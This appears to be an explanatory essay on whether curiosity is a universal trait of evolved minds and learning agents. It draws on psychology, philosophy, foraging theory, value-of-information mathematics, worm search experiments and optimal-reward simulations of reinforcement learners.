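# Curiosity as a Predicted Universal of Evolved Minds and Learning Agents

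## What curiosity is, and the prediction that every mind will have it

Curiosity is the motive to find out something one does not yet know, such as what is in a closed box or where an unfamiliar street goes. Psychologists have studied it since the 1890s, and neuroscientists, philosophers and designers of artificial learning systems now study it too. It appears in human infants within months of birth, and behaviour much like it occurs in rats, monkeys, birds and octopuses. Some researchers have predicted that minds shaped by natural selection will search for information wherever they evolve, including beyond Earth. Whether the prediction extends to machines that learn is a separate question, because they did not evolve from ancestors that had to find food.

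Information-seeking is any behaviour that gathers information, whatever the motive. Curiosity, in the strict sense, is wanting information for reasons that do not depend on an expected external reward. A driver who glances at the fuel gauge to avoid running out of fuel is seeking information, but a passenger is curious if he wonders what a derelict building used to be even though he will never pass it again.

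### Definitions

In *The psychology and neuroscience of curiosity*, Kidd and Hayden (2015) count Daniel Berlyne among the most important figures in the field. Berlyne distinguished perceptual curiosity, which draws an organism towards novel stimuli and fades as they become familiar, from epistemic curiosity, which aims at knowledge and which he thought was mostly human. He also distinguished specific curiosity from diversive curiosity. Specific curiosity is a desire for one piece of information, and a monkey shows it when it works at a mechanical puzzle that holds no food. Diversive curiosity is a general desire for stimulation, of the kind that boredom produces, and a rat with no task shows it by preferring the unfamiliar part of a maze. The two distinctions can be combined, so a bored person leafing through an encyclopaedia shows curiosity that is both epistemic and diversive.

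George Loewenstein proposed in 1994 that curiosity is a kind of deprivation that arises when someone perceives a gap in what they know. On this "information gap" theory, curiosity works like hunger, in that a little information increases it and enough satisfies it. A trivia experiment by Kang and colleagues (2009), described by Kidd and Hayden, fits the theory. People were least curious when they had no clue about the answer or felt sure of it, and most curious when they had some idea but lacked confidence. Some would pay for an answer they could have had for free after the session.

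Many researchers count a desire for information as curiosity only if the information has no immediate use, but others are more inclusive. Forss, Ciria and colleagues (2024), in *A transdisciplinary view on curiosity beyond linguistic humans*, define curiosity broadly as the "intrinsically motivated acquisition of novel information", a definition they mean to cover animals, infants and artificial agents. On this view, someone who pays a small fee to learn how a gamble will turn out, in order to bet better, is not curious. Kidd and Hayden find the definition appealing but hard to apply. They consider a monkey that performs a colour-discrimination task to earn a look at its surroundings. The monkey may wrongly suppose that the view will tell it something it can act on, or natural selection may have favoured gathering information in most contexts. Because an observer cannot easily tell, Kidd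 and Hayden settle for calling curiosity "a drive state for information", whatever causes it. Gottlieb, Lopes and Oudeyer, in *Motivated Cognition*, also take an inclusive view, treating curiosity as a family of mechanisms that range from simple rules that respond to novelty to deliberate monitoring of one's own thinking.

The inclusive usage suits a young field, but not a claim about all minds. Kidd and Hayden find rudimentary curiosity even in *C. elegans*, a roundworm with 302 neurons that explores a new patch of ground for about fifteen minutes and then heads off in a new direction. If that counts as curiosity, the claim that every evolved mind is curious becomes very hard to refute. Under the strict definition, the claim remains an open question. Natural selection doesn't undermine that definition, because a motive is different from its evolutionary function. Animals have sexual desires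 because those desires led to offspring, but few animals desire offspring when they mate. Similarly, a liking for information could have evolved because information tended to be useful, and still motivate an animal that expects no benefit from it.

### Whether an animal can want knowledge without a concept of it

Loewenstein's account requires the curious person to perceive a gap in their knowledge, which makes it hard to apply to a bee. Philosophers have traditionally analysed curiosity as a desire to know. Taken literally, this means that a curious animal must represent knowing, and psychologists still dispute whether even monkeys can represent states of mind as such. Peter Carruthers, a philosopher who thinks that many animals are curious, including bees, concluded that the analysis must be wrong. On his account, curiosity is a desire-like attitude with a question as its content. A lost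 bee flying in loops is in a state with the content *where the hive is*, which doesn't concern the bee's own mind. The state triggers behaviour that evolution and learning have shaped to produce answers. Carruthers compares it with fear, which makes an animal run and so reach safety, even though the animal doesn't represent safety.

This leaves it unclear how an animal could find learning rewarding, since something in the animal has to register that the question is closed. *Natural curiosity* (Nagel, 2023) describes how Carruthers amended his view to address this. When a cat encounters a mechanical toy, groups of neurons that represent *mouse* and *ball* become partly active and prompt stalking or patting, but none prevails. Another group becomes more active exactly when the others fail to prevail, so its activity carries the information *not known*. This activity drives the cat to approach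 and investigate, and the end of the conflict is rewarding. The amendment lets Carruthers grant that the older analysis is partly right while still holding, as he does in *The Contents and Causes of Curiosity* (2024), that a creature can be curious without any concept of minds, including its own.

Nagel thinks he concedes too little. If curiosity served only to end ambivalence, a false belief would do as well as a true one, and it is hard to see why natural selection would favour a drive towards mere decisiveness. Curious animals also seek out uncertainty. In a 1925 experiment, rats that had gone a day without food ignored an open supply of it until they had explored the fresh bedding in their cage, though nothing in the bedding need have puzzled them beforehand. Nagel proposes that curiosity is an appetite for surprise. Creatures like us learn by correcting predictions that fail, so a creature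 that finds surprise rewarding will, in most natural settings, gain knowledge by pursuing it. She uses "knowledge" to mean a state that can exist only if its content is true. She argues that an animal can want such a state without reflecting on it, because it can feel surprise without having a concept of knowledge.

Some later accounts rely even less on concepts. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity*, published in *Mind & Language*, holds that a curious animal need not represent a question either. On this theory, a signal of ignorance directly triggers sniffing, approaching or watching, and makes those actions seem attractive. Part of the case for it is that learning comes in degrees. As a rat pup gradually gets to know a maze, its urge to explore gradually fades, whereas a simple question is either answered or not. Proust (2019) argues that agents can pursue informational goals, and monitor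 their progress, without representing their mental states as mental states. By contrast, Haziza (2022), in *Curious to Know*, defends a refined version of the traditional view that curiosity is a desire to know.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. *The Motoric Theory of Curiosity* grants that curiosity aims at knowledge in the sense that hunger aims at nutrients, since getting knowledge is curiosity's function and satisfies the urge. The remaining dispute is whether a desire is for whatever reliably satisfies it or only for what the animal represents. An octopus can want to know things on the first view, but perhaps only humans can on the second. Experiments on what octopuses do with plastic toys will not settle which view is right.

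### From patches of food to ideas

In *The Evolutionary Psychology of Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, the psychologists Todd and Miller (2017) argued in detail that search is universal among evolved minds. They began by noting that food, shelter and mates tend to come in clumps. Inorganic resources are spread unevenly, so a place next to a rich one is likely to be rich too, and living things clump even more because they reproduce locally. Todd and Miller expect this clumping on the surface of a rocky planet, under the ice of a moon and in the turbulence of a gas giant. They mention a possible exception from Earth's past, the microbial mats of the early sea floor, which may have spread food so evenly that there was little reason to travel.

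A clump also runs out, which forces a choice between exploitation (staying to use what is left) and exploration (spending energy to find out what lies elsewhere). The best time to leave is when the clump's yield drops below the average for the whole environment, taking travel between clumps into account. Animals come close to this with crude rules. One is to leave after a fixed time without a find. Another is to take short steps and sharp turns after each find, then gradually lengthen the steps until the next one. In a computer task, people fishing a series of ponds did nearly as well as possible when they left each pond after a fixed time without a catch.

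Natural selection usually modifies existing machinery because this is quicker than evolving something new. Todd and Miller therefore expect the mechanisms animals use to decide when to leave a berry patch to reappear in mate choice, where an animal must decide how long to assess one candidate before trying the next, and later in the search for ideas. People given three minutes to name animals run through a cluster such as lion, tiger and puma, then jump to pets or farm animals, and the timing of their jumps is close to optimal under foraging theory.

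The evidence that this is reuse, rather than three separate inventions, is suggestive at best. Todd and Miller cite an argument that the mechanisms that direct attention and planning evolved from dopamine-driven mechanisms for finding food. They also cite an experiment in which people who stayed longer in each patch of a spatial task also stayed longer in each patch of memory in a word puzzle. All of this evidence comes from Earth, and the behavioural evidence comes only from humans. But the prediction about search does not depend on reuse. If the same solution evolved three separate times on Earth, it could evolve elsewhere too.

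Todd and Miller include intellectual curiosity among the abstract capacities that reuse could produce, but the steps they spell out concern search rather than curiosity in the strict sense, a liking for information. A forager that leaves each place after a fixed time without food will sample new places without any such liking. Todd and Miller also expect evolved minds to have defences against some information. They argue that since parasites accompany life everywhere, aliens should feel disgust, and may have extended it to bad ideas. Aliens might see our messages as infectious, or just find them boring.

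### Two biologists who expect less

McShea (2017), in *Logic, passion and the problem of convergence*, follows David Hume in dividing intelligence into capacities without feeling, such as logic, calculation and problem-solving, and wants, preferences, cares and emotions. Given certain assumptions, he argues, thinking species on different worlds are likely to converge on the capacities and much less likely to converge on the wants. On Hume's view, reason alone cannot motivate action, so any creature that investigates must want something, though not necessarily information. If curiosity is a motive, it belongs with the wants, where McShea expects minds to differ. An alien could then be an excellent investigator whose inquiries all serve desires that humans would not recognise.

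Dornhaus (2026), in *Aliens Are Likely to Be Smart But Not "Intelligent"*, reaches a mixed verdict by considering the drawbacks of learning. Some solitary bees of the American Southwest feed from a single species of cactus. They recognise its flowers innately and waste no time on others. Bumblebees can learn to feed from almost any flower, but a naive one may take quite a while to learn what a flower is. Selection builds in the best behaviour when it stays the same over many generations, while choosing at random does better if the best behaviour changes too fast or the cues are too unreliable. Learning evolves between these extremes, in conditions that Dornhaus judges common enough to make good problem-solvers likely wherever there is life.

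Human-like intelligence has appeared once, in perhaps one of ten million species, though Dornhaus warns that nobody can estimate the true odds even roughly. She finds sexual selection the most plausible explanation, since large brains may have spread because mates found them impressive. In her view, this makes such intelligence an arbitrary ornament, about as likely to recur as a peacock's tail. Todd and Miller favour the same explanation but conclude that courtship may drive the growth of intelligence on many worlds. Dornhaus agrees that every evolving organism will balance exploration against exploitation, but she infers from the same premises that *costly* exploration will be rare, both on Earth and off it. This is a problem for any argument that a love of knowledge will evolve from the search for patchy food.

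### Machines that learn

Todd and Miller restrict their argument to minds in their initial, naturally evolved form, and say that engineered minds may depart from the evolved pathways and find better methods. Dornhaus adds that machines that copied themselves, with variation, over many generations would evolve too. Current AI systems acquire their behaviour in other ways.

A reinforcement-learning agent learns by acting. At each step it receives an observation, works out which state it is in, and picks an action according to its policy, a rule that gives each available action some probability. The environment then returns a new observation and sometimes a reward, a number that training works to increase. As Nagel explains, the agent keeps an estimate of each action's value, meaning the long-run reward that tends to follow it. In one standard method, an agent that takes action $a$ in state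 $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in state $s'$ changes its estimate $Q(s,a)$ by adding $\alpha\,[\,r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\,]$. The bracketed term is a prediction error, the gap between the agent's old estimate and the one its new experience supports; $\alpha$ sets how far one experience moves the estimate, and $\gamma$ makes distant rewards count for less. These updates spread credit for a win in chess back to the moves that led to it. An agent that always took the action with the highest estimate could get stuck on a mediocre one, so designers often have it act at random a small percentage of the time, which makes it explore without curiosity. Designers can also add an intrinsic reward, which the agent earns for surprise or for learning, regardless of its success at the task.

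A language model starts with pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a very large collection of text. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next one. Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to reduce $-\log p$, where $p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The model takes no actions at this stage and cannot look for anything, because its developers decide what it reads. Later they train it on examples of good answers and on people's preferences between answers, and then often by outcome-based training, a form of reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task such as repairing a program, an automatic check scores the final result, and the update makes the steps of successful attempts more probable. If opening an unfamiliar file helped an attempt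 succeed, the update strengthens that habit too, even though the check scored only the result. Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, and the model can adapt only to what is in its current input, which researchers call in-context learning.

The argument from patches applies to some learning agents. An agent that must act to discover which actions are rewarded has to choose between exploring and exploiting, whether it evolved or was built, but a model in pretraining does not. The argument about reuse does not apply to built agents or to models in pretraining, except that a language model learns from text written by curious animals.

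### Three readings of the prediction

"Every mind will be curious" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them may say nothing about the others.

The *pay-off reading* is that every evolved mind, or every trained agent that has to act, seeks information when its value outweighs the effort and risk of getting it. A cactus bee that ignores other flowers fits this reading because it has little to gain from them. A counterexample would be a species or agent that keeps passing up easily obtained information it could have used to do better, even after ample time to adapt. The argument can become circular, because a defender can always say afterwards that the information cannot have been worth the trouble. To test the reading fairly, researchers have to calculate the information's value before anyone watches the animal.

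The *drive reading* is that every such mind finds information rewarding in itself. *Consciousness*, a paper from 2025, gives one evolutionary rationale: exploring feels good to animals capable of open-ended learning because it leads to knowledge, and knowledge is adaptive. It is an open question whether useful information-seeking requires such a drive. A mind that gathered information skilfully but stopped whenever it had no prospect of an external reward would count against the drive reading. Evidence for the reading has to address Kidd and Hayden's worry about the monkey by ruling out that the animal expects some use for what it learns. A drive could also make an animal gather more information than benefits it, so a mind might satisfy this reading but not the pay-off reading.

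The *knowledge reading* is that every such mind wants to know or understand. If one accepts Nagel's view that an appetite for surprise amounts to a desire for knowledge, this reading follows from the drive reading wherever surprises are a good guide to what can be learned. Where they are not, a mind can have the drive without wanting knowledge. An animal or machine that keeps seeking novelty after it has stopped learning, or that settles for any answer without checking whether it is true, has a drive for stimulation or closure. A few clear cases like these among otherwise capable learners would refute the knowledge reading as a universal claim, but not the drive reading.

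## Working out when information is worth its cost

To put a value on a piece of information, one compares two decisions, one made after an observation and one made without it. The value of information is the expected gain from deciding after the observation, less the cost of observing. Suppose an animal must choose an action $a$ without knowing the state $s$ of its surroundings, and $U(a,s)$ is what it gets. If it can first make an observation with possible results $e$, at a cost $c$, then

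$$V=\sum_e P(e)\max_a\sum_s P(s\mid e)\,U(a,s)\;-\;\max_a\sum_s P(s)\,U(a,s)\;-\;c.$$

The first term is what the animal can expect if it picks the best action after each result. The second is the most it can expect from a single action chosen in advance.

Suppose an animal knows a patch that yields 6 units of food a day. An untried patch nearby yields either 10 units a day or nothing, with equal probability, and its yield never changes. The untried patch averages 5 units, so an animal that had to commit to one patch without knowing more would stay. If it could see from a hilltop which yield the new patch had, it would move half the time and average 8 units a day, so the view is worth 2 units a day. If the new patch instead yielded either 5 units or nothing, the view would be worthless, because the animal would stay whatever it saw. On this measure, information has value only if some possible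 result would change what the animal does.

### Why free information never hurts an ideal decision-maker

The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that $V$ is never negative when observing costs nothing. Let $a^*$ be the best action in ignorance. After any result $e$ the agent can still choose $a^*$, so its best action is then at least as good as $a^*$. Averaging over the possible results gives

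$$\sum_e P(e)\max_a E[U(a)\mid e]\;\ge\;\sum_e P(e)\,E[U(a^*)\mid e]=E[U(a^*)].$$

The equality holds because the agent's beliefs after each result, weighted by how likely that result was, average out to its original beliefs. The gain is strictly positive if some possible result would make another action better than $a^*$. In *Don't Look Now*, Ahmed and Salow compare this to taxation. Giving each American state the tax regime that suits it best works at least as well, in total, as imposing the best single regime on all of them.

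The proof assumes an agent that maximises expected utility and updates its beliefs by the rules of probability. The observation must use up no time, energy or opportunity, and making it must not change anything the outcome depends on. Even then, the guarantee holds only on average, since a good tip can still lead to a losing bet. *Ignorance can be evolutionarily beneficial* (Field and Bonsall, 2017) follows earlier work in giving a biological version, in which reproductive value (roughly, an individual's expected contribution to later generations) replaces utility.

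Each assumption can fail. Rivals may behave differently towards an animal that knows something, and Schmid and Hilbe (2021), in *The evolution of strategic ignorance in strategic interaction*, use two simple models to illustrate how ignorance can evolve even when information is free. The theorem also fails to carry over to agents whose beliefs are too vague for exact probabilities, according to *Can free evidence be bad?*

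Ahmed and Salow's own counterexample concerns inexact perception. An unmarked clock has one hand with sixty possible positions, and a glance shows the hand's position only to within one step. For 60 cents, a gambler can buy a bet that pays a dollar if the position is odd, or one that pays a dollar if it is even. If the hand is at 53, a glance leaves 52, 53 and 54 open, and two of those are even. Wherever the hand is, the glance makes the wrong answer look twice as likely as the right one, so a gambler who trusts it always buys the losing bet. The example works only if the gambler cannot tell exactly what evidence the glance gave her, which philosophers dispute.

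Natural selection can avoid this gambler's problem because it favours whatever response to a glance leaves more offspring, and one possible response is to ignore it. A lineage with a free cue can therefore do at least as well as it would without one, provided that mutation supplies suitable responses and that rivals don't react to its having the cue.

### When finding out costs a day's food

An animal with no hilltop has to visit the untried patch and feed there. On the first day it averages 5 units instead of 6. After that it stays if the patch is rich and goes home if it is empty, averaging 8. Over $T$ days the totals are

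$$\text{try it once: } 5+8(T-1)\qquad\text{stay: } 6T.$$

The trial brings in 1 unit less than skipping it on the first day and 2 units more on every later day. With one day left ($T=1$), the trial yields 5 units and skipping it yields 6. The trial is better from $T=2$, where it yields 13 units compared with 12, and at $T=10$ the totals are 77 and 60.

Suppose that the trip kills the animal with probability $d$ before it has eaten anything. Its expected total from exploring falls to $(1-d)(8T-3)$, so exploring is worthwhile only if $d<(2T-3)/(8T-3)$. This limit is about 8% at $T=2$ and 22% at $T=10$. It stays below 25% however long the animal lives, because knowing about the new patch can raise the animal's average only from 6 to 8.

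Small changes to the example are enough to make exploring a mistake.

| Change to the example (ten days unless stated) | Trying the new patch | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 60, by staying |
| Patches of the new kind are always empty | 54 | 60, by staying |
| The new patch's yield changes at random every day | 59 | 60, by staying |
| The animal has one day to live | 5 | 6, by staying |
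| It forgets what it found and returns to the old patch | 59 | 60, by staying |
| The trip carries a 30% risk of death | 54 | 60, by staying |
| A neighbour will try the patch first, in plain view | 77 | 78, by waiting a day |

Dornhaus expects learning to evolve between the extremes in the second and third rows. Anselme (2023), in *Exploratory search*, argues that exploration is crucial in unpredictable environments, which seems to contradict the third row. The two are consistent if "unpredictable" means that an animal could not have known the patch's quality beforehand. Exploring is worthwhile when ancestors could not have anticipated the answer and it stays true long enough to use.

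Parasitoid wasps, which lay their eggs in other insects, search differently depending on how their hosts are distributed. Eliassen (2009) describes two related species, a specialist and a generalist, that both follow a fixed rule when their hosts are evenly spread. But when the generalist hunts a host that lives in clumps, it adjusts its behaviour to its recent finds, because each find suggests that more hosts are nearby.

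Memory matters less than the table suggests. An animal that stays where it is being fed and leaves when it is not would get the full 77 units without remembering anything from the day before, provided it could find its way home, because its location already reflects what it found that day.

Waiting to copy another animal beats exploring by one unit and avoids the danger, but if every animal waits, there is nobody to copy. Exploring then becomes worthwhile again, so selection may maintain a mixture of explorers and watchers. Field and Bonsall mention evolutionary games in which the disadvantage of sampling sustains a mix of strategies.

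Field and Bonsall also identify conditions in which information is worth nothing, so that any cost makes it a loss. One is an emergency in which only one action leads to survival. Another is a period so constant that the animal could observe only one thing. A third is a cue to which the animal cannot respond. They suggest that sleep may have begun this way, with animals shutting out their surroundings when there was nothing useful to learn. Their model shows only that this could have happened, and they do not deny that sleep has other vital functions.

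### When to leave a patch

In the two-patch example, food never runs out. Where it does, the leaving rule that Todd and Miller use is Eric Charnov's marginal value theorem, which dates from the 1970s. Pyke (2019), in *Optimal Foraging Theory*, introduces it with a hummingbird at a flower. The bird gets nectar quickly at first and then more slowly as it drains the flower, and it needs time to reach another. Let $e(t)$ be the energy it has gained after $t$ minutes at a flower and $\tau$ the travel time between flowers. Its overall rate of gain is $R(t)=e(t)/(\tau+t)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best time to leave, $t^*$:

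$$e'(t^*)=\frac{e(t^*)}{\tau+t^*}.$$

The left side is the bird's current rate of gain, and the right side is its average over the whole trip, including travel. If $e(t)=10\sqrt{t}$, the best stay equals the travel time. With flowers one minute apart, the bird stays one minute and averages 5 units a minute. With flowers four minutes apart, it stays four minutes and averages 2.5.

The theorem predicts longer stays when travel takes longer, and shorter stays in a given patch when the surrounding habitat is richer. Researchers at Oxford found both patterns in the 1970s among birds feeding at artificial patches in aviaries. The average stays also matched the predicted lengths once the calculation included the energy birds used to travel and feed. Pyke judges that, across foraging research, such models have predicted the direction of an effect better than its size.

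However, the theorem gives no reason to seek information. Charnov's forager already knows how patches run down and how far apart they are, so it leaves a patch to get more food and can learn nothing from a new one. Information becomes valuable only when the forager is unsure of something that affects its next decision.

If prey come in clumps, a forager that is uncertain about its patch has a reason to stay a little longer, because it may discover that it is in a good clump. *The foraging benefits of information and the penalty of ignorance* (2006) corrects the leaving rule for such cases. The forager should leave when the rate it can expect from staying, counting what it may yet learn, falls to the threshold, even if its current rate fell below the threshold earlier.

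Uncertainty can also be a reason to leave. *Resource depletion accelerates rate learning but not composition learning in patch foraging* (Kilpatrick and El Hady, 2026) models a forager that is new to an area and knows neither how much food rich and poor patches hold nor what fraction of patches are rich. As it eats a patch down, the way the gaps between finds lengthen reveals how much the patch held. In the simplest version of the model, where all patches are alike, this makes learning up to about three times as fast as in patches that never run down. But the forager can learn what fraction of patches are rich only by visiting more of them, so to learn this it should leave even rich patches early and give up food. The behaviour that brings in the most food differs most from the behaviour that teaches the most when the forager has just arrived.

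Starting with wrong beliefs may do little harm, however. In the same model, some starting beliefs led to 21 times as much error as others after one patch, but long-run intake differed by at most 4.4% because a few finds overrode them. An animal gains little by going out of its way to learn when ordinary feeding corrects its mistakes this quickly. Some real foragers, including bumblebees and inca doves, adjust to how predictable their surroundings are, but *Normative theory of patch foraging decisions* (2020) notes that others don't.

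### Information and the growth of a lineage

Averages such as 77 and 60 are a fair guide when luck varies from one individual to the next, but a drought strikes every plant in a desert in the same year. A lineage's numbers multiply from year to year, so a single year with no survivors ends it, however good the average year is. Over many generations, selection therefore favours the strategy with the highest average *logarithm* of yearly growth.

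In *The fitness value of information*, Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann (2010) worked out what a cue is worth on this measure. In their simplest case, each year is one of two kinds, such as wet or dry, and each organism develops into a form that survives in only one of them. A lineage that always produced the same form would die out in the first year of the other kind, so a lineage does best by producing both. If wet years have probability $p$, it should produce the wet-year form with probability $p$, however many offspring each form leaves in the kind of year that suits it.

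Not knowing the coming year costs this lineage growth equal to the entropy of the environment, $H(E)=-\sum_e p(e)\log_2 p(e)$, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A cue $C$ reduces the uncertainty to $H(E\mid C)$, so the gain in growth rate is

$$H(E)-H(E\mid C)=I(E;C),$$

which is the mutual information between the cue and the environment. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely and the cue is right 80% of the time. Uncertainty falls from 1 bit to about 0.72, so the cue carries about 0.28 bits. The lineage then grows by a factor of $2^{0.28}$, or about 1.21, more each generation than it would without the cue. After ten generations it is about seven times as large as an otherwise identical lineage that lacks the cue.

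This equality requires that all individuals face the same conditions and observe the same cue each year, and that years are independent. Ideal bet-hedging must also be possible both without the cue and after every possible cue. If it is not, mutual information is only an upper limit on the gain. In another of Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues' examples, the wrong form survives and leaves one offspring, while the right form leaves five in one kind of year and three in the other. When both kinds are equally likely, a perfect cue carries 1 bit, which would double yearly growth if the equality held, but here it raises the growth factor from about 2.47 to 3.87, an increase of only 56%.

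*The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) shows that the limit can fail when individuals get different readings of the same environment. Suppose each seed reads the coming season independently and is right 80% of the time. In the case where the wrong form dies, 80% of the seeds match the season every year, compared with half under bet-hedging. Growth rises by a factor of 1.6, or about 0.68 bits, far more than the 0.28 bits in any one seed's reading. The mistakes never affect the whole lineage at once, so they don't threaten it with extinction.

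Not all information is valuable to an organism. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues point out that knowing when the sun rises on Mars involves as many bits as knowing when it rises on Earth, but few if any species on Earth could use the Martian time. Even relevant information has diminishing returns. In the model from *Information and fitness in two-state systems* (2025), each extra bit adds less growth than the one before, so if acquiring each bit also reduces growth by a fixed amount, an organism should at some point stop acquiring more.

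### Bacteria and worms

A seed that waits for rain uses information without searching for it. A bacterium swimming towards food is harder to classify. *E. coli* steers by a chemical gradient, a behaviour called chemotaxis. It swims in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point it in a new direction, and tumbles less often when the concentration of an attractive chemical has been rising over the past few seconds. The bacterium measures the gradient during each run, so the run counts as information-seeking in the broad sense. But the run is also how the bacterium reaches food, so it can learn without giving up progress.

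Infotaxis is a strategy in which the searcher makes the move from which it expects to learn most about where the target is. Infotaxis and chemotaxis lead to the same path when a gradient is smooth and reliable, but differ when the evidence is patchy. Calhoun, Chalasani and Sharpee (2014), in *Maximally informative foraging by Caenorhabditis elegans*, cite two cases in which searchers learn more by not heading straight for the target: moths that zigzag across the wind to find the source of a smell, and people who look for a target by fixing their eyes on a point between its two likeliest locations.

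Calhoun and colleagues asked whether infotaxis explains the fifteen-minute local search of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which Kidd and Hayden count as rudimentary curiosity. They moved worms from a patch of bacteria to a plate with no food and no gradient to follow. The worms turned often and stayed close by at first, then set off on long, straighter paths. The researchers compared this with a simulated searcher that starts out almost certain that food is near and grows less certain each moment it detects none, until it abruptly heads elsewhere. They adjusted three parameters to fit where the worms ended their local search, and the same values also matched how long the search lasted.

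Chemotaxis explained the results less well. If the worms had been reacting to a sudden drop in the smell of food and then getting used to its absence, their turning should have faded gradually, but individual worms switched within a few minutes. Worms taken from a thinner layer of bacteria should also have turned less, because the drop in smell was smaller, but they turned just as often.

Calhoun and colleagues conclude that animals appear to guide their foraging by searching for information, which goes further than their evidence from worms. They also show that a much simpler process can closely approximate the full calculation, and propose a circuit in which one sensory neuron starts the search, another neuron tracks time, and chemical signals set how long the search lasts. If the worm works this way, it has a timer that evolution or experience has set to roughly the length an information-maximising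 searcher would choose. Madirolas, Al-Asmar and colleagues (2023), in *Caenorhabditis elegans foraging patterns follow a simple rule of thumb*, also favour a simple description of the worm's foraging.

A further test would vary the size of the patch a worm has left. The infotaxis model predicts a longer local search after a wide patch, and the chemotaxis model predicts a shorter one. A longer search would show that the worm responds to how food is spread out, which determines how much it can learn by staying. It would not show that the worm wants to know where the food is.

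A stricter use of "information-seeking" would cover only behaviour that selection or learning has shaped partly because of the information it provides. The best outward sign is that an animal gives up food, time or safety to make an observation, and gives up more when the observation would be more useful. The moth's zigzag is a plausible case, and the worm's turning may be one too, but a bacterium's run towards food need not be.

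## Deciding whether information-seeking needs a drive of its own

Information can be worth gathering even for an animal that takes no pleasure in finding things out. It could follow a fixed rule, like the timer that may govern the worm's search, or it could learn from experience that looking around leads to food. The psychologist Clark Hull's influential theory of motivation implied the second explanation, because Hull held that motivation starts from bodily needs such as hunger and thirst, and that anything else becomes rewarding only by being associated with relieving them.

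Singh, Lewis and colleagues explain in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* why most psychologists rejected this account of exploration. Children explore very soon after birth, before they have had much chance to associate exploring with other rewards. A reward learned by association also loses its effect unless the original reward keeps accompanying it, whereas the chance to explore keeps motivating animals without any such pairing. The evidence therefore favours an evolved motive. But evolution might instead have produced an ability to judge when exploring will be useful, and anyone arguing for a drive has to explain why it did not.

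### Searching for the best reward

Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, but an animal learns from signals such as sweetness and pain. The optimal-reward framework, which Singh, Lewis and Barto proposed in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, treats these as two separate functions. A fitness function $F$ scores a whole life $h$, and a reward function $r$ sets the reward that the learner gets at each moment. An outer search, which stands in for evolution, gives each candidate reward function to a newborn learner $A$, lets it live in environments $M$ drawn from a distribution $P$, and keeps the function with the highest average fitness:

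$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\;E_{M\sim P}\;E_{h\sim\langle A(r),M\rangle}\,[F(h)].$$

One of the candidates rewards only fitness, so the best candidate can never do worse than that one. Whenever it does better, selection favours a learner that is rewarded for something besides fitness.

Singh and colleagues tested the idea in two simulations. In the first, the learner moved around a six-by-six grid with boxes in two corners. A closed box always held food. Opening it gave the learner one step to eat the food before it disappeared, and the box then had a 10% chance of closing again at each step. Fitness was the number of times the learner ate. They searched 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on the learner's hunger and on whether the boxes were open, but not on the learner's location.

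In one version, no food appeared during the first half of a 20,000-step life. The best reward function gave 0.3 or 0.5 for having eaten, −0.01 for having just opened a box while hungry, and −0.05 for being hungry otherwise. The smaller penalty kept the learner opening empty boxes, so it already knew the way to them when food arrived. A learner rewarded only for eating mostly waited beside one box for it to close. Some other reward functions made learners open boxes even more often, but those learners neglected eating. However, the best function would keep rewarding the learner for opening boxes long after it had nothing left to learn about them, which is closer to a liking for play than to curiosity in the strict sense.

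The second simulation comes closer to curiosity. A bird lived among three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. It could not see the worm until it got there, and each time it ate, a new worm appeared in one of the other two corridors. The bird learned a model of its world and planned with it, but the model ignored the past, so the bird couldn't keep track of which corridors it had checked. The search could mix two rewards, one for eating and one for doing something the bird had not done in that place for a long time.

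| Reward | Average worms eaten in 10,000 steps |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Best mixture found | 408.7 |

The best mixture gave the novelty reward a weight of 0.989 and the eating reward only 0.147. With the eating reward alone, the bird got stuck because its model kept predicting food where it had eaten before. The novelty reward made up for the bird's poor memory by sending it round the corridors systematically. However, the researchers had included novelty among the possible rewards because they expected it to help. The result shows that selection would favour such a drive in this bird if it arose, but not how readily it would arise.

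### A drive as compensation for a limit

If a drive helps by making up for a weakness, it should become useless as the weakness disappears. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, tested this by putting the worm in plain view and varying how many steps ahead the bird could plan. A bird that could not plan moved at random whatever its reward. At intermediate depths the novelty reward helped greatly, in some cases as much as at least two extra steps of planning. At depths of eight steps or more, enough to cover the longest route to a meal, rewarding only eating was optimal.

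Sorg and colleagues conjecture that, in general, an agent without limits gains nothing from wanting anything but the real objective. The economists Samuelson and Swinkels, whom Singh and colleagues quote, had argued much the same about people. In their view, someone who fully understood how the world works would do best by wanting only descendants, and wanting food and sex is useful because people lack that understanding.

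The experiment with hidden worms shows this more directly because the bird has to search for them. Sorg and colleagues compared the novelty-seeking bird with a planner that was rewarded only for eating worms. The planner remembered which corridors it had checked since its last meal and took into account what it would learn from checking another. It ate about 115 worms per thousand steps, while the bird with the best mixture of rewards ate about 75. So a mind can search well without a separate drive to search, at least in a world of nine squares.

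Not every limit on an agent makes curiosity necessary. In another of their experiments, two squares in the middle of the grid were so dark that the bird could not tell them apart, and its model kept mispredicting what would happen there. A bird rewarded only for eating kept going into the dark squares and coming out on the same side. The best reward function put a weight of −0.963 on the model's errors, so the bird avoided places it could not predict and walked round the dark squares. It ate more than six times as often as the first bird and came within 1% of the best possible rate. The function also put a weight of 0.047 on rarely tried actions, which gave the bird a slight preference for them that faded with experience. For this bird, selection would mostly favour an aversion to surprise. Nagel's proposal that curiosity is an appetite for surprise fits worlds where creatures can learn from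 most of what surprises them, but this bird could not learn from the dark squares.

### What wider searches find

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2019) trained a neural network to compute a learner's reward from the learner's whole history, rather than choosing from a fixed set of candidate rewards. Each learner started with a random policy and learned only from the network's output. The outer search adjusted the network to increase the task reward that learners collected over a lifetime.

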